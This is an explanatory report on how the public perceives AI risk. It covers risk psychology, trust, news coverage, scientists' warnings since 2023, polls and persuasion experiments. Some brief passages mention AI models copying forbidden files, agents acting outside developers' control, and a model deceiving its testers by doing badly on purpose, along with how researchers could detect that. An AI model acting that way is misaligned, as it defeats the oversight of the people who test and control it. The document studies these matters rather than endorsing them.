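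Unknown risk also helps explain why people sometimes react strongly to a small accident. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Slovic and colleagues note that the accident caused no immediate deaths and that experts expected few if any later cancer deaths, yet it greatly damaged the whole nuclear industry. Death counts alone would not have predicted this. The researchers suggested that people treat an accident as information about future trouble. A train crash may kill many people without changing how anyone views trains, because people already know how trains go wrong. A small accident at a nuclear plant can make people suspect that the experts don't fully understand their own technology.

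AI incidents could alarm people even when they do no damage. If a model copies a file that its developer told it not to touch, people will wonder what else it might do. Secrecy makes this worry stronger. Someone who thinks that companies report only a tenth of their incidents will take one report to mean that there were ten.

Fear also spreads more easily between things people see as similar. After someone poisoned packets of the painkiller Tylenol in 1982, people became afraid of other over-the-counter medicines but not of foods, although a poisoner could easily have tampered with those too. Slovic and colleagues take this example from the psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky, who also speculated that people's fear of nuclear power came largely from its similarity to nuclear war. Similarity may also help explain why participants in Longoni, Cian and Kyung's experiments generalised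 one AI's failures to others.

One limit of this research is that the dimensions come mostly from group averages, and individuals differ. Some people see most beneficial technologies as safe, while others see the same technologies as both useful and risky. The results also depend on the method. When people say only which hazards are alike, they group murder with war and terrorism, even though murder has very different ratings for dread, control and the other characteristics. Slovic and colleagues conclude that there is "no universal cognitive map" of risk. Researchers have since used similar scales to study AI, but mainly for known uses, such as medical diagnosis and driverless cars. These studies don't show how people rate a system whose existence they only suspect.

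### How trust falls and how talk changes a risk

When people can't judge a technology for themselves, their view of it depends largely on whether they trust those in charge. In a study published in 1993, Slovic asked college students how 45 imaginary news events about a local nuclear plant would affect their trust in its managers. Bad events lowered trust much more than good events raised it. The only good event that raised trust a lot was giving a board of local citizens the power to shut the plant down.

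Slovic gave several reasons why trust is easier to lose than to gain. Events that destroy trust, such as an accident or a lie, usually happen at a particular moment and make the news, while trustworthy behaviour consists mostly of days on which nothing goes wrong. People also tend to believe bad news more readily than good news. And once they distrust an organisation, they avoid it or interpret its actions in the worst way, so they rarely find out if they were wrong.

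The comparison was not entirely fair, because it is hard to invent a good event as important as a cover-up. Later research on genetically modified food also found that people's reactions depended on what they already thought, and that bad news affected supporters less than the asymmetry would suggest. But a company that keeps secrets can lose trust when a single one comes out, while the things it was honest about attract no attention.

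This may also be why denials accomplish so little. When a company says it has no hidden superintelligence, people don't readily believe such good news, and few of them can check it. The one event that succeeded in raising trust in Slovic's study suggests that a company would do better to give outsiders real power over it, such as the power to stop a release. This approach remains untested for AI companies.

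News about a risk also changes as people pass it on. Social amplification of risk is the process by which media, institutions and conversation make a risk seem larger or smaller than specialists judge it to be. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) compares this process to a signal passing through amplifiers, which it calls stations. Scientists, government agencies, newspapers, campaign groups and friends can be stations. Each one selects part of what it receives, interprets it, adds its own values and passes on a new message.

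Amplification happens in two stages. In the first, information about the risk passes from one station to another. In the second, people respond, for example by selling their houses, protesting or demanding new laws, and their responses have further effects. The accident at Three Mile Island led to stricter rules and more opposition to nuclear power around the world, and Kasperson and colleagues think it may even have increased concern about chemical plants and genetic engineering.

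The same process can make a risk seem smaller, as it has with smoking and with radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. Specialists can also begin the selection. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed the pesticide ethylene dibromide when people were very worried about contaminated food and water. It concentrated on food and water, although it knew that people also inhaled a significant amount from leaded petrol. Journalists and politicians therefore heard about the danger in food and water but not in the air.

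This account suggests that secret technologies are especially prone to amplification. Kasperson and colleagues note that people tend to believe a statement more when they hear it several times, particularly from different sources. If one anonymous employee says a company has a frightening model, and ten websites repeat it, readers may think ten sources agree. Someone could try an ordinary product and report that the story was exaggerated, but only the company can do this for a secret one, and people may think it has a reason to lie.

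The messenger's reputation matters too. A famous scientist can get people to pay attention to a message with little factual content, at least for a while, but a press release from the nuclear industry may persuade nobody. An AI company offering reassurance has the same disadvantage as the nuclear industry.

Social amplification is a rather loose explanation. Kasperson and colleagues called it a "fledgling conceptual framework" and left open whether it would ever predict which risks become controversial. Almost any outcome fits the framework if public outcry counts as amplification and indifference counts as attenuation. They also denied that there is a "true" risk from which society's view departs, which makes it hard to say how much amplification has occurred. The idea is most useful for tracing how a particular story changed as it spread.

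This is one of the few explanations that researchers have applied to AI. Hugo Neri and Fabio Cozman (2020) used it to study Twitter posts about AI from 2007 to 2018. They found that the image of AI as risky was mostly associated with existential risk, which became a popular subject in late 2014. They also found that experts' public statements had spread this image, rather than any disaster. The study concerned open warnings about future AI, not rumours about hidden systems.

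### Reasonable suspicion and conspiracy belief

Some people are much more likely than others to believe that powerful organisations are hiding something. In a telephone survey of 348 people in New Jersey, published in 1994, the sociologist Ted Goertzel found that people who believed one conspiracy theory were more likely to believe others, even on unrelated subjects. Believers also tended to trust other people less and to worry more about losing their jobs. Later research has repeatedly found that a general tendency to see conspiracies is one of the best predictors of belief in any particular one.

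Politics influences whom people suspect. In the 2020 survey by Cox and Halpin, Republicans were more suspicious of technology companies and Democrats of oil companies. Someone who believes that AI companies are hiding a superintelligence may therefore be expressing a general view of big business or the other party. Researchers don't appear to have measured which traits predict belief in hidden AI specifically. But Goertzel's survey found that job insecurity was associated with belief in conspiracies, and job loss is one of the most common worries about AI, so people who worry about losing their jobs to AI might easily also believe that companies are hiding a more powerful version.

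None of this shows that a particular suspicion is false. Companies and governments do hide things, and someone who suspects everybody will sometimes be right. It is more useful to ask what evidence would change that person's mind.

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20% chance that a company has a secret superintelligence. Inspectors then search the company's computers and find nothing. If she thinks they had an 80% chance of finding such a system if one existed, her estimate should fall to about 5%. If she thinks they had only a 10% chance, perhaps because the company chose which computers they saw, her estimate should fall only to about 18%. Either reaction can be reasonable, depending on how good the inspection was, and she can say what a better inspection would look like.

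A person may become more confident that a company is hiding a dangerous capability when inspectors find nothing, because he takes this as proof of how well the company hides things. But he would also have become more confident if they had found something. Inspection results can't support his belief if no result could count against it.

The philosopher Brian Keeley described in 1999 how this kind of belief tends to grow. When evidence fails to appear, believers have to suppose that more people are in on the secret. At first they suspect only a few managers of lying, then also the inspectors, the regulators who appointed them, and the journalists who found nothing. Eventually they have to distrust almost everyone who could provide information, which leaves them little reason to believe anything about the subject.

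It is reasonable to suspect that a model is deceiving its testers, as long as the person who suspects it accepts that some test could count against the suspicion. The suspicion can seem impossible to disprove, since a deceptive model would try to produce good test results. But researchers can examine the model's internal workings, or compare its results when it has a reason to do badly with its results when it doesn't.

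In at least one case, a government agency really was ahead of the public in an important technology, public-key cryptography. It lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. Each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps private the only key that can unlock it. James Ellis of the British intelligence agency GCHQ showed in 1970 that such a system was possible, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. American researchers published the general idea in 1976 and essentially the same method as Cocks's in 1977. GCHQ did not reveal its work until 1997.

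A person who suspected in 1975 that an intelligence agency had made a major discovery in cryptography would have been right, though she could have found no public evidence for it. But the agency, GCHQ, was only about four years ahead of outside researchers, who made the same discovery independently. GCHQ kept its secret for more than twenty years, but the method was public for most of that time, so the agency was hiding only who had discovered it first.

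Frontier AI would be harder to hide completely than public-key cryptography, which a few mathematicians could work out on paper. Developers need huge data centres to train a frontier model, and these use so much electricity that neighbours, power companies and satellites can detect them. This makes it unlikely that an unknown organisation has secretly built a superintelligence, but detecting a well-known company's data centre gives outsiders much less evidence about what the company is running there.

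## News coverage and scientists' warnings since ChatGPT

Most people get their ideas about unreleased models from others, often through the news. Researchers have measured how much journalists write about AI, how often they mention danger and whom they quote. None appears to have counted stories about secret or unreleased AI, but their results describe the wider coverage of AI.

### How much journalists write about danger

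Shortly before ChatGPT's release, leading American newspapers more often called AI disappointing than a threat to humanity. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, analysed 208 articles about AI that The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal published between July 2021 and June 2022. The most common criticism, in 53% of the articles, was that AI had technical shortcomings. Only five articles mentioned mass job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared, and when they did, someone was usually criticising the ideas as unrealistic.

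News coverage of AI grew after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) covers 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, published from six months before the launch to six months after it. The average rose from 132 articles a month before the launch to 842 after it. The true increase may have been smaller, because the researchers found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages.

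The share of articles containing words about danger, such as "risk", "harm" or "warn", rose less sharply, from 37.7% to 44.8%. But because the total number of articles grew so much, the number containing these words rose from about 50 to 380 a month. A regular news reader would have seen AI and danger mentioned together far more often, even if each article had been no more alarming than before.

The articles also became more alarming. Two people each read 400 of the sentences with danger language and judged AI's role in them. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences before the launch and about two-thirds afterwards. In the rest, it had another role, such as being neutral or helping to prevent harm. Much of the increase concerned particular dangers, such as fraud and cheating in exams. But the share of sentences about broad or unspecified threats, which left readers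 to imagine what AI might do, also roughly doubled, to nearly 30%.

The share of language about warnings tripled. Ryazanov and colleagues collected articles up to 31 May 2023, and many prominent scientists had publicly warned about AI by then, so some of this increase must have come from journalists reporting those warnings. The researchers don't claim that ChatGPT caused the changes they found.

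Coverage of AI risk has kept growing since. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, searched 387,051 Wall Street Journal articles for ones that contained both an AI term and a risk term. These made up 0.31% of the newspaper's articles in 2016 and 7.70% in 2025, with a particularly sharp rise after 2022. The search can include articles in which the danger is a minor point. Shen also sorted the articles by type of risk. Four types, which did not include failures of AI systems themselves, were prominent enough to track from day to day: privacy and security, misinformation, deliberate misuse, and social and environmental harm.

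Freie Universität Berlin's *Neue Publikation* (2026) describes a study by Bárbara Mota of 6,829 articles published from 2010 to 2024 in twelve major newspapers, half in the global North and half in the South. Their coverage of AI and politics more than sextupled in the two years after ChatGPT's launch, as journalists wrote about disinformation, elections and regulation.

Existential risk is a small part of news coverage of AI. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) gathered 42,853 English-language articles on AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify the 16,312 that reported a negative effect and to classify the harms. Existential risk appeared in 7.24% of these, or just under 3% of all the articles. Half of the articles reporting negative effects mentioned societal risks,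 such as job losses and political deception, and a third mentioned legal risks, such as privacy violations and discrimination.

When Allaham and colleagues checked a sample of GPT-4o's classifications, about 15% were clearly wrong, and they could not read articles behind paywalls. The 7% is therefore approximate, but even with errors of this size, the press is unlikely to have written mainly about extinction. News priorities also resemble the public's, since Americans tell pollsters they worry more about misinformation and privacy than about the end of humanity. Journalists may have influenced the public's priorities, or they may write about what their readers already care about.

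Right-leaning outlets in the 27 countries mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones did (9.1% versus 6.8%). *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) found that in the United States, right-leaning outlets wrote most about malicious use of AI, and left-leaning ones about social, economic and environmental harm. Yet by September 2026, American liberals were much more worried than conservatives that AI would end humanity. If partisan news had caused that difference, left-leaning outlets would probably have written more about extinction than right-leaning ones did. Their coverage may have changed after these studies ended in October 2024.

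Other studies have found that AI news is mostly neutral or favourable. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* reports that 18.3% of 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025 were positive and 5.1% negative. Carma, a media monitoring company, analysed 12,000 articles from 2025 and rated 57% of them positive, according to Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*.

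These results can be consistent with frequent talk of danger. Two of the five main themes in the headlines were investment and market growth, and a headline about soaring chip sales is positive even if the article mentions job losses. Carma also surveyed 6,300 people in 19 countries or territories and found that in most of them, the press made the public seem more excited about AI than it was. If so, people have not simply adopted the tone of the news, which is more positive than they are.

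### Whom journalists quote

People from technology companies have long been the main voices in AI news. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a 2018 study in which industry supplied 33% of sources, almost twice as many as universities. Vicsek and colleagues found someone from a company in 155 of their 208 articles and an activist in only eight. Barakat's *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that 67% of the people quoted in New York Times articles on AI from January to March 2024 worked in commercial technology. These studies count sources differently, so their figures don't show that the industry's share has grown.

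Articles differed greatly depending on whom they quoted. Of those that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71% mainly described benefits, while 56% of those that quoted a former employee of a company mainly described harms or problems. This doesn't show that the former employees made the articles critical, because a journalist already writing a critical story has more reason to look for a former employee to quote.

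Barakat also noticed that The New York Times called people in the industry "AI experts" but called a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, an "outside expert". A reader who sees this often may come to think the people who really understand AI all work for AI companies. That would make it easier to believe the companies know something important that nobody else does.

Journalists also tend to write as though it is inevitable that AI will transform society. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of coverage in The New York Times and leading newspapers in the Netherlands and Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. João Magalhães and Rik Smit found that all three newspapers presented AI's impact as unavoidable but its direction as uncertain, and compared AI with nuclear weapons. That comparison may suggest secrecy as well as destruction, since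 governments built the first nuclear weapons in secret. Magalhães thinks that calling AI inevitable has served large technology companies because it leaves less room for resistance.

### Whether the public thinks AI is exaggerated

Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* reports that, despite all the coverage, only 21% of Americans thought people described AI as a bigger deal than it really was. Another 36% thought people described it as "a smaller deal" than it was, and 36% thought the descriptions were about right. Pew surveyed 5,023 adults in June 2025, more than a year before the warnings of autumn 2026.

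Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that she felt saturated by headlines about AI and found it notable that so few people thought AI was overhyped. She took this to mean that people accept AI is important and won't go away.

The 36% who think AI is bigger than people make out could include someone who believes a company is hiding a superintelligence, a doctor who thinks her colleagues underrate AI's ability to read scans, or a clerk who thinks politicians are ignoring job losses. Pew did not ask who was playing AI down or whether they were doing so deliberately.

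Some of the fear also predates the coverage, since films gave many people an idea of what dangerous AI would look like decades before they used a chatbot. Yam said she couldn't remember any film about a sinister smartphone, but when Pew asked people to describe AI's risks in their own words, a notable share mentioned *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in both of which machines turn on people.

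### The main warnings, 2023 to 2026

The first big public warning after ChatGPT was an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published on 22 March 2023. It called on AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the leading developers did not. Its signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal professor who helped develop the methods behind modern AI, and Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook. Elon Musk, who set up an AI company that same month, also signed.

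On 1 May 2023, The New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google after a decade there. Hinton had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio and Yann LeCun. He said he had once thought AI smarter than people was decades away, but no longer did. He also said he wanted to talk about the dangers without having to consider the effect on Google. He added that Google had acted very responsibly, so he was not accusing it of hiding anything.

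Four weeks later, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like reducing the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The people building the most powerful AI had thus publicly agreed that it might kill everyone, though the statement did not commit them to any action.

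In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be safe and controllable. Hinton and Bengio signed again, along with people from outside the field as different as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The heads of the leading AI companies, who were openly trying to build superintelligence, did not sign this one.

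The next major warning came from someone much less famous, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On 8 September 2026, he announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Coxon had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and said he was leaving the industry.

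According to Stanciuc, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but he didn't say it was fake. He thought researchers who could see the hazards carried on because they expected a competitor to go faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not decide by themselves whether to develop such AI.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and estimated the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. His estimate was a personal judgement that nobody can check against past cases.

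On 8 October, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio asked the companies' employees to do what Coxon had done. He challenged a common reason for staying, that a company is safer with cautious people working inside it.

### Why an insider's warning suggests hidden knowledge

Professors who warn about AI usually base their warnings on public information, but Coxon may have used unreleased models and read test results that Anthropic has not published. When someone like that gives up a well-paid job to warn the public, it is natural to wonder what he saw.

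Suppose a man thinks there is a 10% chance that a company is hiding an alarming test result. He also thinks a researcher would have a 50% chance of resigning in public protest if the result existed and a 20% chance if it didn't. A resignation should then raise his estimate to about 22%. A warning from a professor who couldn't have known about the result is equally likely in both cases, so it should leave the estimate at 10%, however eminent the professor is.

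The insider's resignation is weaker evidence when the company is large. Among thousands of employees, somebody will probably quit in protest eventually, whether or not the company is hiding anything. The man in the example might then think a resignation was 80% likely if the company had nothing to hide and 90% likely if it did, and his estimate would rise only to about 11%.

What the insider says matters more. Coxon's main complaint was about the race between companies, which anyone can see from outside. Hubinger was forecasting the next ten years, and *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, September 2026) reported that he considered current models low-risk. Neither of them said that Anthropic was hiding a dangerous model. Hubinger's most important inside information was that the company had no plan for a problem it expected to face, which outsiders could have guessed but not confirmed.

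People may still hear more in such warnings than the speakers intended. AI companies often have confidentiality agreements with their employees, so when an insider's warning is vague, listeners can suppose that the speaker isn't allowed to give details.

Outsiders have the different advantage of being trusted, as Anthropic's survey found that people trust independent experts more than AI companies. Someone who has just left a company, as Hinton and Coxon had, may have both advantages, because they have seen its work from the inside but no longer depend on it for a job. Their knowledge will soon be out of date, though, because companies replace models within months.

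### Whether the warnings are hype

Critics say that talk of extinction makes AI companies look important and draws attention away from harm they are already doing. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) cites Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff, two critics of technology companies, for the argument that stories about a superintelligent takeover distract the public and regulators from the economic and computing power these companies have gained. It separates already observable risks, such as job losses and the concentration of power, from the speculative risk that a superintelligence will have the wrong goals. It also argues that an investment bubble makes the distraction worse.

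A related criticism is that big companies want fear of AI to lead to rules that only they can afford to follow. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large companies were encouraging fear of extinction because they didn't want to compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify.

The criticism fits some warnings much better than others. The heads of three AI companies signed the 2023 extinction statement, which advertised the power of their technology and required no sacrifice from them. But Coxon gave up his job and said his former employers were irresponsible. Bengio asked the companies' employees to leave, which would deprive the companies of staff they need. A ban on superintelligence would stop the companies from building a product they hope will be enormously profitable. It is hard to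 see these last three as advertising, even if the companies gained some publicity from them.

Hubinger's case is less clear, because he still works for Anthropic. By saying that Anthropic's technology might kill everyone, he implied that it would become extremely powerful, which investors might like to hear. But he also admitted that the company didn't know how to make superintelligence safe, which few companies would want to advertise.

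Existential risk appeared in only about 7% of the articles on AI's harmful effects that Allaham and colleagues studied, so it took little coverage away from other dangers up to October 2024. The critics who worried about distraction were writing about 2025, when coverage may have been different. Huber describes an experiment by researchers including Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, in which people who read about extinction remained aware of AI's present harms. Regulators with limited time may still be easier to distract than survey respondents.

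A company's warning can be true even if the company benefits from it, but the company's motive is a good reason to look for evidence from people who don't share it. Hinton, Bengio and Coxon provide some independent support, although they can't settle how large the risk is, and other eminent scientists disagree with them. LeCun, for instance, has repeatedly called fears of extinction exaggerated.

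People who accuse AI companies of hype think the technology is weaker than the companies claim, while people who suspect a hidden superintelligence think it is stronger. Both groups think the companies are misleading them, and each can take the same warning as confirmation.

### Whether the warnings of autumn 2026 changed opinion

Coxon's announcement had 104 million views by the following day, according to *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026), a personal newsletter. X counts a view each time it displays a post, so fewer people than that read it, and many of them were not American.

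The Quinnipiac University Poll provides the best available comparison because it has asked American adults more than once whether AI will do more harm than good or more good than harm in their day-to-day lives. The table gives the percentage who chose each answer.

| Date of poll | More harm than good | More good than harm | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 44 | 38 | 18 |
| March 2026 | 55 | 34 | 11 |
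| September 2026 | 53 | 34 | 13 |

Opinion barely changed between March and September, and it moved slightly away from the warnings. The Quinnipiac University Poll's March survey of 1,397 people had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September margin was similar, chance alone could produce a difference of almost five points between the two polls. A large rise in pessimism is therefore unlikely, but a small one could have gone unnoticed.

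The big change came earlier, between April 2025 and March 2026, when the share expecting more harm rose by 11 points. During those months, the share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%, and the share of workers worried that it would make their own jobs obsolete rose from 21% to 30%. If people were becoming gloomier about daily life, worry about work is a more obvious reason than the call to prohibit superintelligence, which came out in the same period.

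Quinnipiac found that 38% of people were "very concerned" in both March and September, but these results can't be compared in the same way. The March question was about AI in general and the September question was about a threat to human survival, so the matching figures don't show that fear of extinction stayed the same.

Other polls give only a rough idea of what changed. The share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast was almost the same in Pew's February survey as in AP-NORC's September one, but the two pollsters worded their questions differently. YouGov's finding that liberals have become more worried about AI ending humanity is relevant, but it compares 2023 with September 2026, so most of the rise could have happened before anyone had heard of Coxon.

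In 2023, concern in Pew's surveys jumped while people were discovering ChatGPT and scientists were issuing their first big warnings. The warnings of September 2026 came without a comparable new experience for the public, and responses to Quinnipiac's polls hardly changed. This is weak evidence that ChatGPT did more than the warnings to change opinion in 2023. Many people may also have made up their minds by 2026, so another warning could have little effect.

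Comparing polls from before and after an event can't show what would have happened without it. In September 2026, leaders of AI companies were also calling for slower development, there were reports of AI agents acting outside their developers' control, and people were using AI for more everyday tasks. If the warnings made people more pessimistic and useful products made them less so, the two effects could have cancelled out.

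The warnings may also have changed beliefs that Quinnipiac's question doesn't measure. A woman who uses AI to plan meals and translate letters can expect it to do her more good than harm this year and still think, after reading Hubinger's reply, that it might kill her within ten years. The question doesn't measure suspicion either. Coxon could have convinced many people that Anthropic was hiding something without changing what they expected AI to do in their daily lives.

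Many people can change their minds without changing a poll's totals. If 5% of Americans became pessimistic after reading about Coxon and another 5% became optimistic because a chatbot helped them at work, the totals would stay the same. Quinnipiac interviewed different people each time, so its polls can't detect this. A pollster would have to interview the same people twice and ask whether they had seen the warnings. Even then, those who had seen them might differ from the others in ways that affected their opinions. Researchers can avoid that problem by deciding at random who reads a warning. All these polls came before the November 2026 report on unreleased models, so they can't show how people reacted to it.

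## Experiments on what warnings and AI news do to belief and trust

Several researchers have tested warnings about AI by choosing at random who sees them, and others have questioned the same people before and after a film, an article or a talk. Most measured how dangerous people think AI is, but few measured trust.

### What extinction headlines change

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest of these studies, three experiments conducted in the first half of 2024 with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Three groups each saw five headlines with their opening lines. One group read that AI might destroy humanity, another read about present harms such as biased decisions and misinformation, and the third read about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news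 items in the style of The New York Times so that the items would differ in topic but not in style.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rise was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 of every 100 readers moving up one point and the rest not moving. On a scale from 1 to 10, also used in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31, which is about half as large in proportion to the length of the scale. That rise could be due to chance once the researchers allowed for the 69 hypotheses they had registered in advance. At the usual threshold, three or four of those would look significant even if the headlines had no effect.

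The headlines probably made readers think AI was slightly more dangerous. Participants, including those who had just read about extinction, still thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

The participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. The samples were not probability samples, though the researchers balanced them for politics and gender. Like other survey experiments, these can't show how long the effect lasts or what months of such headlines would do.

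### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Hoes and Gilardi ran the experiments mainly to test the critics' argument that extinction warnings distract people from present harms. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how to assess such risks, quotes a 2023 editorial in the journal Nature: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee called the fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems such as cyber attacks and disinformation, although it did not rule out a catastrophe.

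If the critics are right about ordinary readers, people who saw the extinction headlines should have cared less about present harms than people who saw none. The results were mixed:

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Change after extinction headlines | Clear of chance after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's potential to cause them (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's potential to cause them (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | No |
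| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | No |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | No |

Only the drop of 0.42 supports the critics. It is larger than the rise in fear of catastrophe, measured on the same kind of scale, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the article's title slightly overstates the result. But the drop did not recur in the third experiment, which had more participants, each of whom answered questions about every harm instead of a random selection. Most of the other changes were increases. Frightening people about one effect of AI seems, if anything, to make them slightly more worried about the rest.

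Hoes and Gilardi tested members of the public, however, while the House of Lords committee was worried about policymakers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see AI as human, makes the same distinction. It treats the experiments as evidence that talk of extinction does not distract individuals from present risks, but leaves open how such talk affects funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. Hoes made a similarly limited claim in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present ones.

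*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes the institutional version of the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Critics point out that investment in AI soared and technology executives gained influence while people were talking about extinction. This supports their case only if the talk caused those changes and the changes drew effort away from present harms. The article offers a simpler explanation for the investment, which is that ChatGPT made people both keen to put money into AI and worried about where it was heading. It concedes that executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could be a distraction, as could a warning that is abstract, concerns only systems that don't yet exist and openly plays down current harm.

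Many warnings don't meet that last condition. A scientist who says that AI might kill everyone has not told anyone to stop worrying about biased hiring software. To find out whether governments were distracted anyway, researchers would have to look at how governments spent their time and money, for instance by comparing how many hearings and research grants went to each kind of danger before and after the big warnings of 2023.

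### How far arguments and talks move people

In 2023, Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to make the public more aware of existential risks, ran ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, before and after reading an article or watching a video about it. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised it about five points more than articles did.

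All 500 people saw a warning, so there was no control group. People who answer a question, read something alarming and then answer the same question again can easily guess how the researcher expects their answer to change. Some would also give a different number the second time regardless of what they had read.

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by the research group AI Impacts, shows how large this problem can be. The group asked Americans how likely it was that very advanced AI would cause humanity's extinction or leave it substantially disempowered, then showed each person one of eleven arguments and asked again. The group introduced one of the eleven, a dummy, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but wrote in it only that AI might contribute a great deal to making music. Readers rated the dummy third most compelling. It ranked third from bottom at raising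 estimates of the danger, ahead of two genuine arguments.

In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average rise for the genuine arguments was about 1.3%. People changed their answers much more often, in both directions, when they used a slider, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. AI Impacts called the project "small and scrappy", and readers shouldn't rely on its exact figures. But if nearly as many people lower their estimates as raise them after reading a case for alarm, much of the movement is noise, and a study that counts only the increases will count some of that noise as persuasion.

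In an earlier round with 40 people, each argument came with counterarguments listed beneath it, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates went up overall. Many news stories about a warning also quote someone who disagrees with it, so experiments that show people only one side may overstate the effect of such stories.

The argument that many experts are worried did worst of all. A reader of the AI Impacts post suggested that the number in the text might explain this. The text gave 5% as an example of the chance that experts assign to extinction, while participants' own estimates averaged 24% before they read anything, so someone who started at 24% had good reason to lower their estimate. If this is right, a warning that includes a number will move people's estimates towards that number, whether they started above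 or below it. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%, published in September 2026, could have frightened people who had never thought about the subject and mildly reassured those who expected worse.

Researchers find much bigger effects when they ask people whether they have changed their minds than when they compare people's answers. In a pilot experiment described in *Effective AI Outreach*, 79% of participants said they had become more concerned about catastrophic risks after spending an average of three minutes with educational material. Some participants may have said this to be polite, and they may not have clearly remembered how concerned they were beforehand.

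Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, studied a much stronger intervention. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. His 13-minute talk was followed by a 35-minute conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, who raised objections, and then by audience questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed a survey both before and after. It asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power for humanity, assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded.

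The mean answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, about the same increase Georgiadis found with short articles and videos, and 61% of the 89 attendees chose the same range both times. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%. Attendees chose from seven ranges, and the researchers counted each range as its midpoint, so a few people near the middle changing their answers could move the median from "40–60%" to "60–80%".

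People who had heard little about the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 in that group, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered theirs and nobody raised them, though ten people are too few to show anything about experts in general. These results fit the idea that warnings mainly affect people new to the argument, which would also help explain why the warnings of autumn 2026 had little visible effect on Quinnipiac's polls.

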